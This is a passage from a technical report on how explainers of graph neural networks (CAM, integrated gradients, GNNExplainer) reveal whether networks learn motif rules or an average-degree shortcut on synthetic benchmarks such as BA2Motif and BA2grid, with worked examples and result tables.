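# What explanations of graph neural networks reveal about how they generalise

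## Message passing, inductive bias and the explanation tools

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects and the links between them. In a molecule, the objects are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. Applications of GNNs include drug design, global weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026, *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*). In graph classification, the network gives one label to a whole graph, for example whether a molecule causes mutations.

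High accuracy on unseen graphs does not show how a graph neural network arrives at its labels. It may recognise a particular substructure, or it may add up something much cruder, such as the number of links at each node. Researchers try to find out with post-hoc explainers, which assign importance scores to the nodes, edges or features of an input after training. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda used such scores in *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks* to infer a network's inductive bias, roughly the assumptions that lead it to one rule when several fit the training data.

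### Message passing on a five-node graph

A graph consists of nodes joined in pairs by edges. The neighbours of a node $v$ are the nodes that share an edge with it, and the degree of $v$ is the number of neighbours it has. Each node also has a vector of features, which might encode the type of an atom. When the nodes have no information of their own, a common choice is to give them all the same initial vector.

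Most GNNs work by message passing, a step that every node performs at the same time:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{Upd}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathrm{Agg}\big(\{\mathrm{Msg}(h_v^{(l)}, h_u^{(l)}) : u \in N_v\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ layers and $N_v$ is the set of its neighbours. Msg computes a message from each neighbour, Agg combines the messages into one vector, and Upd merges that vector with the node's own. Agg must not depend on the order of the messages, because the nodes of a graph have no natural order. It can be a sum, a mean or a maximum, for example.

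An example graph has five nodes. Nodes a, b and c form a triangle, c also links to d, and d links to e. Every node starts with the value 1. The message is the neighbour's value, the aggregation is a sum, and the update adds the node's own value to that sum.

| Node | Neighbours | Degree | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| b | a, c | 2 | 3 | 10 |
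| c | a, b, d | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| d | c, e | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| e | d | 1 | 2 | 5 |

After one layer, each number is the node's degree plus one. Nodes a, b and d all have the value 3, although a and b belong to the triangle and d does not. The second layer brings in the neighbours' degrees, and d's value becomes slightly lower than those of a and b because one of its neighbours is the dead end e. In general, $L$ layers bring a node information from nodes up to $L$ links away, though only a little about the farthest ones. After two layers, the number at e reflects the fact that d has another neighbour, but it takes a third layer to reflect how many links that neighbour has.

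The second layer does not detect the triangle itself, either. Node a scores 10 because its neighbours have degrees 2 and 3, and a node whose two neighbours had the same degrees but were not linked to each other would also score 10.

Graph classification requires combining the node vectors into a single vector. Sum pooling does this by adding them, which gives 15 for the example after one layer. A readout then turns the pooled vector into a score, called a logit, for each class. Fontanesi and colleagues use a linear readout, so the logit of class $y$ is $\theta_y \sum_v h_v^{(L)}$, where $\theta_y$ is a learned weight vector. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the most probable class.

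Sum pooling lets even a one-layer network respond to a property of the whole graph. If the layer outputs each node's degree minus a constant $t$, the sum over all nodes is positive exactly when the average degree exceeds $t$. The network can therefore classify graphs by their average degree, even though each node's output depends only on its own degree.

### Inductive bias

A training set might have copies of the five-node graph above as its positive graphs and chains of five nodes as its negative ones. "Contains a triangle" labels every graph correctly. So does "average degree above 1.8", since the positive graphs average 2 and the chains 1.6. Both are label rules, meaning rules a person can state that assign every graph its label, and the data fit both equally well.

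Whatever does decide is the inductive bias. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define it as what allows a learning algorithm to prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. It can sit in the architecture or in a regularisation term, such as a penalty on large weights, and they count the optimisation algorithm among its sources too. A more formal version goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) writes it out. The bias of a learning algorithm $A$ is a minimal set of assumptions $B$ from which, given the training data $D$ and a new input $x$, the prediction follows by deduction:

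$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash A(x, D)$$

Under both definitions the bias belongs to the learning algorithm. Fontanesi and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the implicit assumptions that allow a model to generalise. They locate these assumptions in the model's learned parameters, so their usage also includes preferences acquired during training. Some of the bias is certainly present before training. *Deep Graph Learning will stall without Network Science* (2025) points out that message passing without trainable parameters already computes similarity scores between nodes, and that a single round is enough to approximate how many neighbours two nodes share.

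Discussions of what a GNN "does" tend to conflate what its architecture can represent, what the trained network has learned, and why it succeeds on new graphs.

What an architecture can represent is a matter for proof. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), Xu, Hu and colleagues compared message passing with the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a procedure from 1968 that repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and the labels of its neighbours. They proved that a message-passing network can separate two graphs only if the test separates them as well. A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles defeat both. All the nodes in both graphs have two neighbours, so with identical starting features every node keeps the same vector as every other, whatever the weights. Xu and colleagues also designed an architecture that reaches the ceiling, the Graph Isomorphism Network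 (GIN), whose layer is

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(l-1)} + \sum_{u \in N_v} h_u^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

where MLP is a small ordinary neural network and $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number. The five-node example is this layer with $\epsilon = 0$ and the MLP left out. Other aggregators fall short of the ceiling. A mean preserves the proportions of different neighbours and loses their number, while a maximum loses repetitions. In the example, averaging over a node and its neighbours would leave every node at 1 for ever, and degree would never enter the computation. More discriminating networks do exist, modelled on versions of the test that label groups of $k$ nodes at once, but as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes, their cost grows as $n^k$ for a graph of $n$ nodes, which confines them to small graphs.

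A trained network computes one of the functions its architecture can represent, but proofs about representation do not determine which one. Wittig and colleagues start from this gap and ask when a message-passing network trained on a finite set of small graphs will approximate a target function on graphs of any size. The sufficient conditions they find are demanding. The target must vary smoothly across the space of graphs and be within the architecture's reach. Every possible graph must be close to one of the training graphs, and the training loss must include a penalty that limits how sharply the network's output can change between nearby inputs. A network that fits the training graphs under this penalty cannot be far wrong on the graphs between them. Ordinary benchmarks do not provide such a training set or include the penalty.

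How well a network does on new graphs depends on those graphs as well as on the network. If they come from the same source as the training graphs, the triangle rule and the degree rule of the imagined training set do equally well. The two rules disagree on a ring of five nodes, which has an average degree of 2 and no triangles. If the label depends on triangles, the degree rule is a shortcut, a rule that fits the training distribution but fails once an incidental regularity changes. An out-of-distribution test, which uses graphs drawn differently from the training graphs, can expose this shortcut where test accuracy on similar graphs cannot.

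### How three explainers produce scores

Class activation mapping (CAM), which researchers first developed for image networks, exploits the linear readout. Multiplying a sum by a weight vector gives the same result as multiplying each term and then summing:

$$\mathrm{logit}(y) = \theta_y \sum_v h_v^{(L)} = \sum_v \theta_y h_v^{(L)}$$

The term $\theta_y h_v^{(L)}$ is the importance score of node $v$. With a readout weight of 1, nodes a to e in the one-layer example have scores of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to the logit of 15. Fontanesi and colleagues chose CAM because it has no settings to tune, which makes the comparison between architectures fairer.

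CAM describes the final addition exactly, but it describes the input less directly, because by the last layer each node's vector already includes information from surrounding nodes. The method assumes that the final node vectors reflect the importance of the input nodes, an assumption that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) call heuristic and possibly untrue in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. They also note that the network has to end in global pooling followed by a single fully connected layer. The version of CAM that Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* sets negative scores to zero, whereas the formula above keeps them.

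Integrated gradients works from the input end. The plain gradient of the output with respect to a feature measures how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly. Yuan and colleagues describe the weakness of that measure, saturation: where the output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for a feature that did a great deal to bring the output there. Integrated gradients therefore follows the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, often a vector of zeros, to the actual input:

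$$\mathrm{score}(i) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. In practice, a finite sum over points on the path approximates the integral. If a network accepts edge weights, the same calculation can score edges.

On the five-node graph, integrated gradients and CAM give the same scores with either one layer or two, because the example is linear and all nodes start at 1. They disagree once the features differ. If e starts at 2 in the one-layer case, the logit rises from 15 to 17, because the extra unit counts once at e and once at its neighbour d. CAM scores a node by what has collected there at the last layer, so it raises both nodes by one, to 4 for d and 3 for e. Integrated gradients scores a node by what its own features contribute, so it credits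 both units to e, which gets 4, while d stays at 3.

GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced in *GNNExplainer*, searches for a small part of the graph that keeps the prediction intact. *Graph Learning* (2025) calls explanations of this kind factual, as opposed to counterfactual ones, which identify a minimal part whose alteration changes the prediction. Ying and colleagues formalise the search as maximising the mutual information between the prediction and a subgraph of limited size. For a network with fixed weights, that means minimising the uncertainty that remains about the prediction when only the subgraph is available. A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all, so the method learns a soft mask instead:

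$$\min_M\ -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbb{1}[y=c]\,\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\ X\big)$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, which holds a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 elsewhere. $M$ holds a trainable number for each edge, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps that number to between 0 and 1. Multiplying $A$ by $\sigma(M)$ entry by entry ($\odot$) scales each edge by its mask value. The trained network $\Phi$ then runs on this weighted graph with the original features $X$, and gradient descent adjusts $M$ to maximise the probability of class $y$ while the network stays fixed. Because the mask could otherwise keep every edge, Ying and colleagues add a penalty on its total size and an entropy penalty that pushes its values towards 0 or 1. They then drop the edges with low values. A second mask can select features in the same way. The procedure is the same for graph classification,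 except that the remaining edges may form disconnected pieces.

One step in the derivation of this objective holds only for convex functions, and neural networks are not convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but report that, in their experience, the search usually led to good explanations when the penalties were in place. Yuan and colleagues raise a different concern about soft masks in general. A value such as 0.4 can introduce new evidence into the graph, because an edge at 40 per cent strength is a different input from one that is present or absent.

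GNNExplainer scores edges and CAM scores nodes, so to compare them, Longa and colleagues convert edge scores to node scores by giving each node the average of its edges' values. Suppose a mask assigns 0.9 to each side of the triangle formed by a, b and c, 0.2 to the edge from c to d, and 0.1 to the edge from d to e. Nodes a and b then get 0.9, d gets 0.15 and e gets 0.1. Node c gets 0.67, less than the other two corners, only because the average includes its weak edge to d.

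### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility measures how closely a set of scores resembles a given label rule, by comparing the scores with a mask that marks the nodes the rule makes relevant. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant node has a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

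For the triangle rule, the relevant nodes are a, b and c. For a degree rule, the mask marks nodes with three or more links, which here means only c. The triangle mask has three relevant nodes and two irrelevant ones, which gives six pairs to compare. The one-layer CAM scores rank the relevant node higher in four pairs and tie in two (a against d and b against d), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The degree mask gives four pairs, and c scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1.

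| Scores for a, b, c, d, e | Triangle mask | Degree mask |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, one layer: 3, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CAM, two layers: 10, 10, 13, 9, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge mask above, averaged: 0.9, 0.9, 0.67, 0.15, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the nodes, and the masks overlap, so one set of scores can match both masks perfectly, as the two-layer scores do. Fontanesi and colleagues compute the AUROC for each test graph, average over the graphs, and take the mask with the highest average as the one the network has picked up. They prefer plausibility to measures such as accuracy because it requires no cut-off between important and unimportant nodes. Longa and colleagues, who use the same measure on training graphs, stress that plausibility depends completely on how one defines the mask.

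Faithfulness, a different property, is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers usually estimate it without a human-made mask, by running the model again on altered graphs, for example with the high-scoring nodes removed. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a network only adds up node degrees, a faithful explanation of it will match the triangle mask poorly. An explainer with a built-in tendency to highlight dense clusters would match that mask well even if the network ignored triangles.

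### From importance scores to inductive bias

Fontanesi and colleagues say their method connects a downstream explanatory pattern with the upstream inductive bias of the message-passing architecture. The full inference goes from importance scores to an explanatory pattern, then to a label rule, and then to an inductive bias.

An explanatory pattern is the kind of node or edge that scores high across many graphs. In the motif pattern, the high-scoring nodes belong to a particular small subgraph, such as a triangle or a grid, and in the degree pattern they are nodes with many links. Inferring a pattern from the scores assumes that the scores are faithful, meaning that high-scoring nodes drive the output. It also assumes that the candidate masks include the right one. If there are only two masks and the one with the higher AUROC is chosen, a network that follows a third rule would be assigned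 to whichever mask its scores resemble more.

A pattern shows only where in the graph the importance lies, so inferring a label rule from it requires an assumption about how the network uses the graph to determine the label. Inferring "average degree above a threshold" from the degree pattern assumes that the network adds up degrees in roughly that way. A network that counted the nodes with three or more links, or one that responded only to the largest degree, could produce much the same pattern. Likewise, inferring "contains a triangle" from the motif pattern assumes that the network tests for the triangle itself and not for some combination of neighbouring degrees that usually occurs inside one.

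The last link, from rule to bias, assumes that the network's architecture could represent competing rules and that these rules fitted the training data equally well. It also assumes that the architecture or the training procedure, rather than one set of random starting weights, determined which rule the network learned, so that retraining would produce the same rule. Fontanesi and colleagues define inductive bias as the assumptions that make generalisation possible, so the rule must also be the reason the network labels new graphs correctly.

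## Three architectures with perfect accuracy and two label rules

Some datasets that researchers use to test explainers have the same flaw as the imagined training set of triangles and chains, because two label rules fit them equally well. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda trained three GNN architectures on four such datasets. All the networks labelled every graph correctly, but one architecture's explanations matched the expected motifs poorly. While looking for the reason, the researchers found that a graph's average degree determines its label on three of the datasets.

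### The datasets and the networks

All four datasets start from Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs. These are random graphs that grow one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The label depends on what is attached to the BA graph.

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | BA graph with a five-node cycle | BA graph with a house |
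| BA2grid | BA graph alone | BA graph with a 3×3 grid |
| GridHouse | BA graph with a grid or a house | BA graph with both |
| HouseColors | BA graph with at least one blue house | BA graph with at least one green house |

A house is a square with a triangle on top, so it has five nodes and six edges. Only HouseColors has informative node features, with each node colored blue, green or red. In the other three datasets all nodes start with the same value.

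Luo, Cheng and colleagues built BA2Motif to test their own explainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020). They treated the motif as the ground truth and judged an explanation by how well it ranked the motif's edges above all others. Longa and colleagues designed the other three datasets and took some care to avoid shortcuts. In the grid dataset, the BA graphs have 15 to 30 nodes in the class without a grid and 6 to 21 in the class with one. Adding the nine-node grid gives both classes the same range of sizes, so a network cannot tell them apart by counting nodes. In HouseColors, each graph has one to three houses, including a single-coloured one whose colour determines the label. All the other nodes have random colours.

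Two of the architectures are convolutional, meaning that each message-passing step has a layer of its own with its own weights. One is GIN. The other, GraphConv, applies separate weight matrices to a node's own vector and to the sum of its neighbours' vectors:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = f\Big(W_1^{(l)} h_v^{(l)} + W_2^{(l)}\sum_{u \in N_v} h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

where $f$ is an activation function. The third architecture, the Graph Echo State Network (GESN), is recursive: it repeats a single layer.

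$$h_v^{(l+1)} = f\Big(\bar{W} x_v + W\sum_{u \in N_v} h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

According to *Beyond Homophily with Graph Echo State Networks* (2022), $K$ repetitions of this step amount to $K$ convolutional layers that share their weights and each receive the node's original features $x_v$. A further difference, which *Ring Reservoir Neural Networks for Graphs* (2020) calls crucial, is that $W$ and $\bar{W}$ keep their random initial values and only the readout is trained. The designer controls the scale of the random weights, which has to be small enough for the repeated step to converge to the same node vectors from any starting state. In such a contractive system, a node's effect on others shrinks with each link it crosses, so a node's final vector depends mostly on nearby nodes.

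Fontanesi and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of each dataset, chose the settings by five-fold cross-validation and kept the best network of each architecture. These networks had an accuracy of 1 on the training, validation and test graphs.

### A second rule behind low motif scores

With CAM, the AUROC of GESN's importance scores against the motif mask was 0.806 on BA2grid, 0.769 on BA2Motif and 0.696 on GridHouse. GIN had 0.954, 0.911 and 0.903 on the same datasets. A random explainer gets about 0.5, so GESN's scores were related to the motifs, but only loosely, even though its accuracy was perfect. The gap disappeared on HouseColors, where all three architectures reached at least 0.947 with both CAM and integrated gradients.

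Fontanesi and colleagues then inspected the explanations by hand and compared the average degrees of the graphs in each class.

| Dataset | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 1.87 to 1.93 | 2.20 to 2.40 |
| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | 2.06 to 2.30 | 2.34 to 2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03 to 2.35 | 2.03 to 2.35 |

In the first three rows, every class 1 graph has a higher average degree than every class 0 graph, so a threshold anywhere in the gap labels all of them correctly. For this rule, Fontanesi and colleagues made a second mask that marks the nodes that pull the average up, which their text defines as nodes with a degree greater than 3. *Exposing Inductive Biases of Deep Graph Networks through Explainable AI*, a later summary of the same work by Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, gives the condition as three or more. Against the degree mask,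 GESN's CAM scores had an AUROC of 1.0 on all three datasets, and integrated gradients gave 1.0, 1.0 and 0.987.

Fontanesi and colleagues left GNNExplainer out of this comparison because they considered it unreliable. Its plausibility against the motif mask ranged from 0.367 to 0.887, but most values were closer to those of the random explainer than to those of the other two methods. They excluded it before they discovered the second rule, and it was low motif plausibility for GESN that led them to that rule. They do not report GNNExplainer's plausibility against the degree mask.

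### Why average degree separates the classes

Fontanesi and colleagues establish the rule from the ranges in the table but do not derive it. This report adds the derivation below.

When all nodes start with the same value, a one-layer network with sum pooling can compare the average degree with a threshold of 2 by adding up $d_v - 2$ over all nodes, where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$. Because every edge adds one to the degrees of two nodes, a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has a total degree of $2m$, and

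$$\sum_v (d_v - 2) = 2m - 2n = 2(m-n)$$

The average degree itself is $2m/n$.

The published averages fit BA graphs in which each new node makes a single link. Such a graph is a tree (a connected graph without cycles), so it has one fewer edge than it has nodes. In BA2Motif, the tree has 20 nodes and 19 edges, and one more edge connects it to the motif. A five-node cycle adds 5 edges, for a total of 25, and a house adds 6, for a total of 26. Both kinds of graph have 25 nodes. The sum is therefore 0 for the cycle graphs and 2 for the house graphs, and the averages are 50/25 = 2 and 52/25 = 2.08, as in the table. An even mixture of the two kinds would average 25.5 edges per graph, which is consistent with the averages of 25.48 in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) and 25.49 in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*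 (2026).

The same arithmetic works for the other two datasets if one edge connects each motif to the tree.

| Graph | $m - n$ | Sum of $(d_v - 2)$ | Independent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid, class 0 (tree alone) | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| BA2grid, class 1 (grid) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| BA2Motif, class 0 (cycle) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BA2Motif, class 1 (house) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GridHouse, class 0 (house only) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
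| GridHouse, class 0 (grid only) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| GridHouse, class 1 (both) | 5 | 10 | 6 |

For BA2grid, the table implies an average degree of $2 - 2/n$ without a grid and $2 + 6/n$ with one. With $n$ between 15 and 30, the first runs from 1.87 to 1.93 and the second from 2.2 to 2.4, which are exactly the published limits. Longa and colleagues gave the two classes the same range of sizes, which removed node count as a shortcut, but the label can still be inferred from the edge count, and so from the average degree.

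In GridHouse, the average works as a rule only because the graphs happen to be similar enough in size. A graph with only a grid averages $2 + 6/n$ and a graph with both motifs averages $2 + 10/n$, so a small grid-only graph can have a higher average than a large graph with both motifs. For example, a grid-only graph with 15 nodes would average 2.4, while a graph with both motifs and 29 nodes would average 2.34. The sum does not depend on size. It is at most 6 in class 0 and always 10 in class 1.

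The last column of the table shows that a degree rule and a structural rule are not clean opposites here. The number of independent cycles in a connected graph is $m - n + 1$, the number of edges one has to remove to leave a tree. The sum of $(d_v - 2)$ is therefore twice this number, minus 2. A network that adds up degrees in these datasets is in effect counting cycles, which are what the motifs add to the trees. It does so without locating any cycle, and it could not distinguish a house from two separate triangles. The two rules differ in whether the network responds to the particular arrangement of links that makes a house or a grid.

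Any network that does respond to the arrangement must also build it up from degrees, because identical features don't distinguish the nodes. Longa and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Two of the eight architectures they trained were GraphSAGE, which took the mean of neighbours' features, and the Graph Attention Network, which takes a weighted mean, so neither can detect degree when all nodes start with the same features. Neither reached the required 95 per cent training accuracy on any of three datasets without features, including BA2grid and GridHouse. On HouseColors, where the nodes have colours as features, both had a test accuracy of 0.99.

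The degree rule also fails on HouseColors. Each house adds two independent cycles whatever its colour, and graphs of both classes have between one and three houses, so edge counts do not help predict the label and the ranges of average degree are the same. GESN's CAM scores reached 0.994 against the motif mask on this dataset, so GESN can identify the nodes of a motif when degree does not help. This result does not show that it recognised the shape of a house, because a network that detected patches of one colour would also give high scores to the nodes of a uniformly green house.

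The formula also helps in choosing between the two definitions of the degree mask. A node with one link contributes −1 to the sum, a node with two contributes 0, and a node with three contributes +1. Nodes with exactly three links therefore raise the average above 2, which favours the definition in the later summary.

We can estimate how well node degree alone would match the motif mask. In a large BA tree, about two thirds of the nodes have one link and a sixth have two. In a grid, the corners have two links, the middle nodes of the sides have three and the centre has four. If each node's score is its degree, a corner outranks all the tree's end nodes and ties with the nodes that have two links, so its AUROC is 0.67 + 0.17/2, or 0.75. The same calculation gives about 0.87 for the side nodes and 0.92 for the centre, and the average over the nine grid nodes is 0.82. The estimate is rough because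 the trees in BA2grid are small and the calculation leaves out the connecting edge. But GESN's actual values were 0.806 with CAM and 0.808 with integrated gradients, about what one would expect from a network that only adds up degrees.

### Two explainers and one network

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN has an inductive bias towards the degree rule, while the convolutional networks have one towards the motif rule. The table below gives both sets of their results. The first number in each cell is the AUROC against the motif mask, and the second is against the degree mask.

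| Dataset and network | CAM: motif / degree | Integrated gradients: motif / degree |
|---|---|---|
| BA2grid, GESN | 0.806 / 1.0 | 0.808 / 1.0 |
| BA2grid, GIN | 0.954 / 0.822 | 0.863 / 1.0 |
| BA2grid, GraphConv | 1.0 / 0.731 | 0.904 / 0.952 |
| BA2Motif, GESN | 0.769 / 1.0 | 0.776 / 1.0 |
| BA2Motif, GIN | 0.911 / 0.812 | 1.0 / 0.412 |
| BA2Motif, GraphConv | 0.843 / 0.965 | 0.893 / 0.958 |
| GridHouse, GESN | 0.696 / 1.0 | 0.777 / 0.987 |
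| GridHouse, GIN | 0.903 / 0.847 | 0.834 / 1.0 |
| GridHouse, GraphConv | 0.953 / 0.9 | 0.823 / 1.0 |

The GESN rows support the conclusion, since both explainers favour the degree mask by a wide margin on every dataset. In the other six rows the explainers mostly disagree. CAM favours the motif in five of them, and integrated gradients favours degree in five. They agree only on BA2Motif, where both favour the motif for GIN and degree for GraphConv. The GraphConv result contradicts the claim about convolutional networks.

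In the remaining four rows, the answer depends on the explainer. For the same trained GIN on BA2grid, someone using CAM would conclude that the network had learned to recognise the grid (0.954 against 0.822), while someone using integrated gradients would conclude that it had learned to add up degrees (1.0 against 0.863).

Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the pattern in the right-hand column to the method's use of gradients. They argue that when the input features are all identical and meaningless, the nodes with the highest degree would be the most influential. A plausible mechanism is that a node's value enters the computation once at the node itself and once through each of its neighbours, so a node with many links has more ways to affect the output, whatever rule the network follows.

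If that is right, integrated gradients would also produce the degree pattern for a network that recognises grids. Its perfect scores for GESN would then not support the degree rule, leaving CAM as the only evidence that GESN uses it. However, the account does not fit GIN on BA2Motif, where the features were just as meaningless. Integrated gradients ranked every motif node above every other node there, but did no better than chance at picking out the well-connected ones (0.412). Longa and colleagues found a similar exception when they applied both methods to one GIN, on a dataset without node features in which the label depends on the number of star-shaped subgraphs. CAM always gave the centre of a star the highest importance and integrated gradients did the opposite, even though the centre has by far the most links. The two explanations had essentially the same plausibility. They also had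 essentially the same fidelity, which measures how the prediction changes when the network receives only the explanation or only the rest of the graph.

So integrated gradients do not always favour well-connected nodes, and the disagreement about GIN on BA2grid remains unresolved. The network may recognise grids, with integrated gradients overstating the importance of degree. It may instead add up degrees, with CAM overstating the importance of the grid because CAM uses the last layer, where the vector of a grid corner already includes information from its better-connected neighbours. The network may also combine the two rules, since they agree on every training graph and training therefore does not penalise combining them.

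Removing or isolating the grid would not show which rule a network has learned, either. Both rules put a 3×3 grid on its own, with an average degree of 24/9, or 2.67, in class 1, and the remaining tree, with an average below 2, in class 0. Longa and colleagues found that, for the best combinations of network and explainer on this dataset, high fidelity coincided with high plausibility. A network that adds up degrees could produce that result as well as one that recognises grids. Only graphs on which the two rules disagree can distinguish these networks.

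In their later summary, Fontanesi and colleagues use only CAM because they observed that its explanations were more stable than those of the other two methods. This doesn't resolve the disagreement, since a method can be consistently wrong. They also drop the simple contrast between architectures, reporting that GIN and GraphConv can learn either rule, depending on the number of layers and the solution that training reaches.

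The GESN result is the firmest in the study, but its implications for recursion are uncertain. Unlike the other two architectures, GESN repeats one layer and leaves that layer untrained, and Fontanesi and colleagues name the untrained weights as a source of additional bias. Contractive random weights favour information from nearby nodes, and when all nodes have identical features, the most immediate information is the number of neighbours. Testing a trained recursive network, or a GIN with frozen random layers, would show which difference matters. The tables also cover only one selected network per architecture and dataset, with no measure of how much the values would vary if training were repeated.

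### Benchmarks with more than one correct explanation

Explainer benchmarks usually provide one mask per graph and count any departure from it as the explainer's error. On BA2Motif, such a benchmark would give CAM's explanation of GESN an AUROC of only 0.769, although the same scores match the degree mask perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that an explainer may do badly with some architectures only because the assumed ground truth is not the rule that the network learned. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, had already warned that it is not always clear whether a model used the ground truth in its decisions.

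Even a network that relies on the motif may use only part of the information. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the problems that Faber and colleagues identified in 2021. One is redundant evidence. If part of a motif is enough to determine the label, there is no reason to expect an explainer to return all of it. In BA2grid, for example, Longa and colleagues note that a single square already distinguishes the two classes. Another problem is that a network may treat one class as the default. In BA2Motif, it could learn to detect only houses and predict "cycle" whenever it finds none. No explainer could then discover the cycle, because the network never uses it. Conversely, a trivial explanation, such as a node's nearest neighbours, may match the mask and score well without any connection to what the network computes.

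Longa and colleagues saw signs of default classes in their own experiments. On GridHouse, explanations of class 1 that scored well on plausibility also scored well on fidelity. But for class 0, explanations that highlighted the house or the grid had low fidelity, and those with high fidelity included parts of the BA graph. They call such networks lazy. On the star dataset, they gave the trained networks only the supposed ground truth, which was one to four separate stars without the surrounding graph. Every network put all of these inputs in the class for three or four stars.

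One remedy is to accept several masks. For a node classification task in which more than one path can justify a label, Longa and colleagues scored each explanation against every valid path and kept the highest score. An explainer that finds a different valid path therefore gets credit, even if the network did not use that path. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) uses no masks. It generates a graph meant to be typical of a class and checks whether the network assigns it to that class with a probability close to 1. For BA2Motif, however, a high probability for the house class would not show whether the network had responded to a house or to the extra edge.

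Researchers still use BA2Motif with a single ground truth. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* describes the motif nodes as the known ground truth, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* describes the motif as what determines the label. The second study also extends the dataset in two ways. One extension adds a class whose motif is a five-node clique, in which every node links to every other. This clique has ten edges, so each graph in the new class has 30 edges on 25 nodes if the tree stays the same, and average degree still separates all three classes. The other extension removes one edge from the motif in a third of the graphs and puts these graphs in a third class, to test how models handle incomplete motifs. In this version average degree no longer separates the classes, because a house graph that loses an edge has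 25 edges, the same number as an intact cycle graph with a different label.

*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious response. It cites the existence of other valid explanations among the limitations of the synthetic datasets. The method starts from real collections of molecules and finds a ground truth with the relabelling procedure of the Weisfeiler–Lehman test. Each atom starts with a colour that stands for its chemical element, and after three rounds its colour represents a particular arrangement of atoms up to three links away. The method looks for a colour that is much more common in one class than in the other, then discards all molecules that break the rule "this colour is present exactly when the label is 1" (or 0), so the rule has no exceptions in those that remain. The mask marks every atom within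 the relevant distance of an atom with that colour. Message-passing networks can learn such a rule because it does not require them to distinguish more than the Weisfeiler–Lehman test can.

The resulting collection, OpenGraphXAI, has 15 datasets of between 901 and 5,872 molecules, and the published code can produce more than 2,000 others. Fontanesi and colleagues trained a GIN on each of the 15 and compared explainers. CAM came first on 13. Over the whole collection, neither integrated gradients nor GNNExplainer ranked significantly above a random explainer. The test again measures agreement with a supplied mask, so the result supports CAM in the dispute over GIN only if the networks relied on the marked atoms.

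The filtering ensures that one rule is valid, but not that it is the only valid one. Five of the datasets have a colour for each class, and in these either colour is enough to classify a molecule, since its absence identifies the other class. In the charlie dataset, the colour for class 1 takes three rounds to compute, while the colour for class 0 takes none because it only marks a certain kind of atom. The GIN that Fontanesi and colleagues selected for charlie has one layer, and it made no errors on the training, validation or test molecules. A single layer cannot compute a colour that depends on atoms three links away, so this network must have used a simpler rule, most likely the presence or absence of that kind of atom. Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 1.0 on class 0 but 0.406 on class 1, where CAM reached only 0.599. The benchmark counts the class 1 values as explainer failures,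 although the network could not have detected the motif that the explainers were supposed to find.

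## How depth and training move a model from degree to motif

The comparison of GESN with GIN and GraphConv did not control for the number of layers. Cross-validation picked a single network per architecture, and Fontanesi and colleagues did not report how many layers each had. Their follow-up from the same year, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, varied the number of layers and kept many networks of each kind. The explanations of shallow GINs and GraphConvs matched the degree mask, and those of deeper ones matched the motif mask.

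### Plausibility from one layer to five

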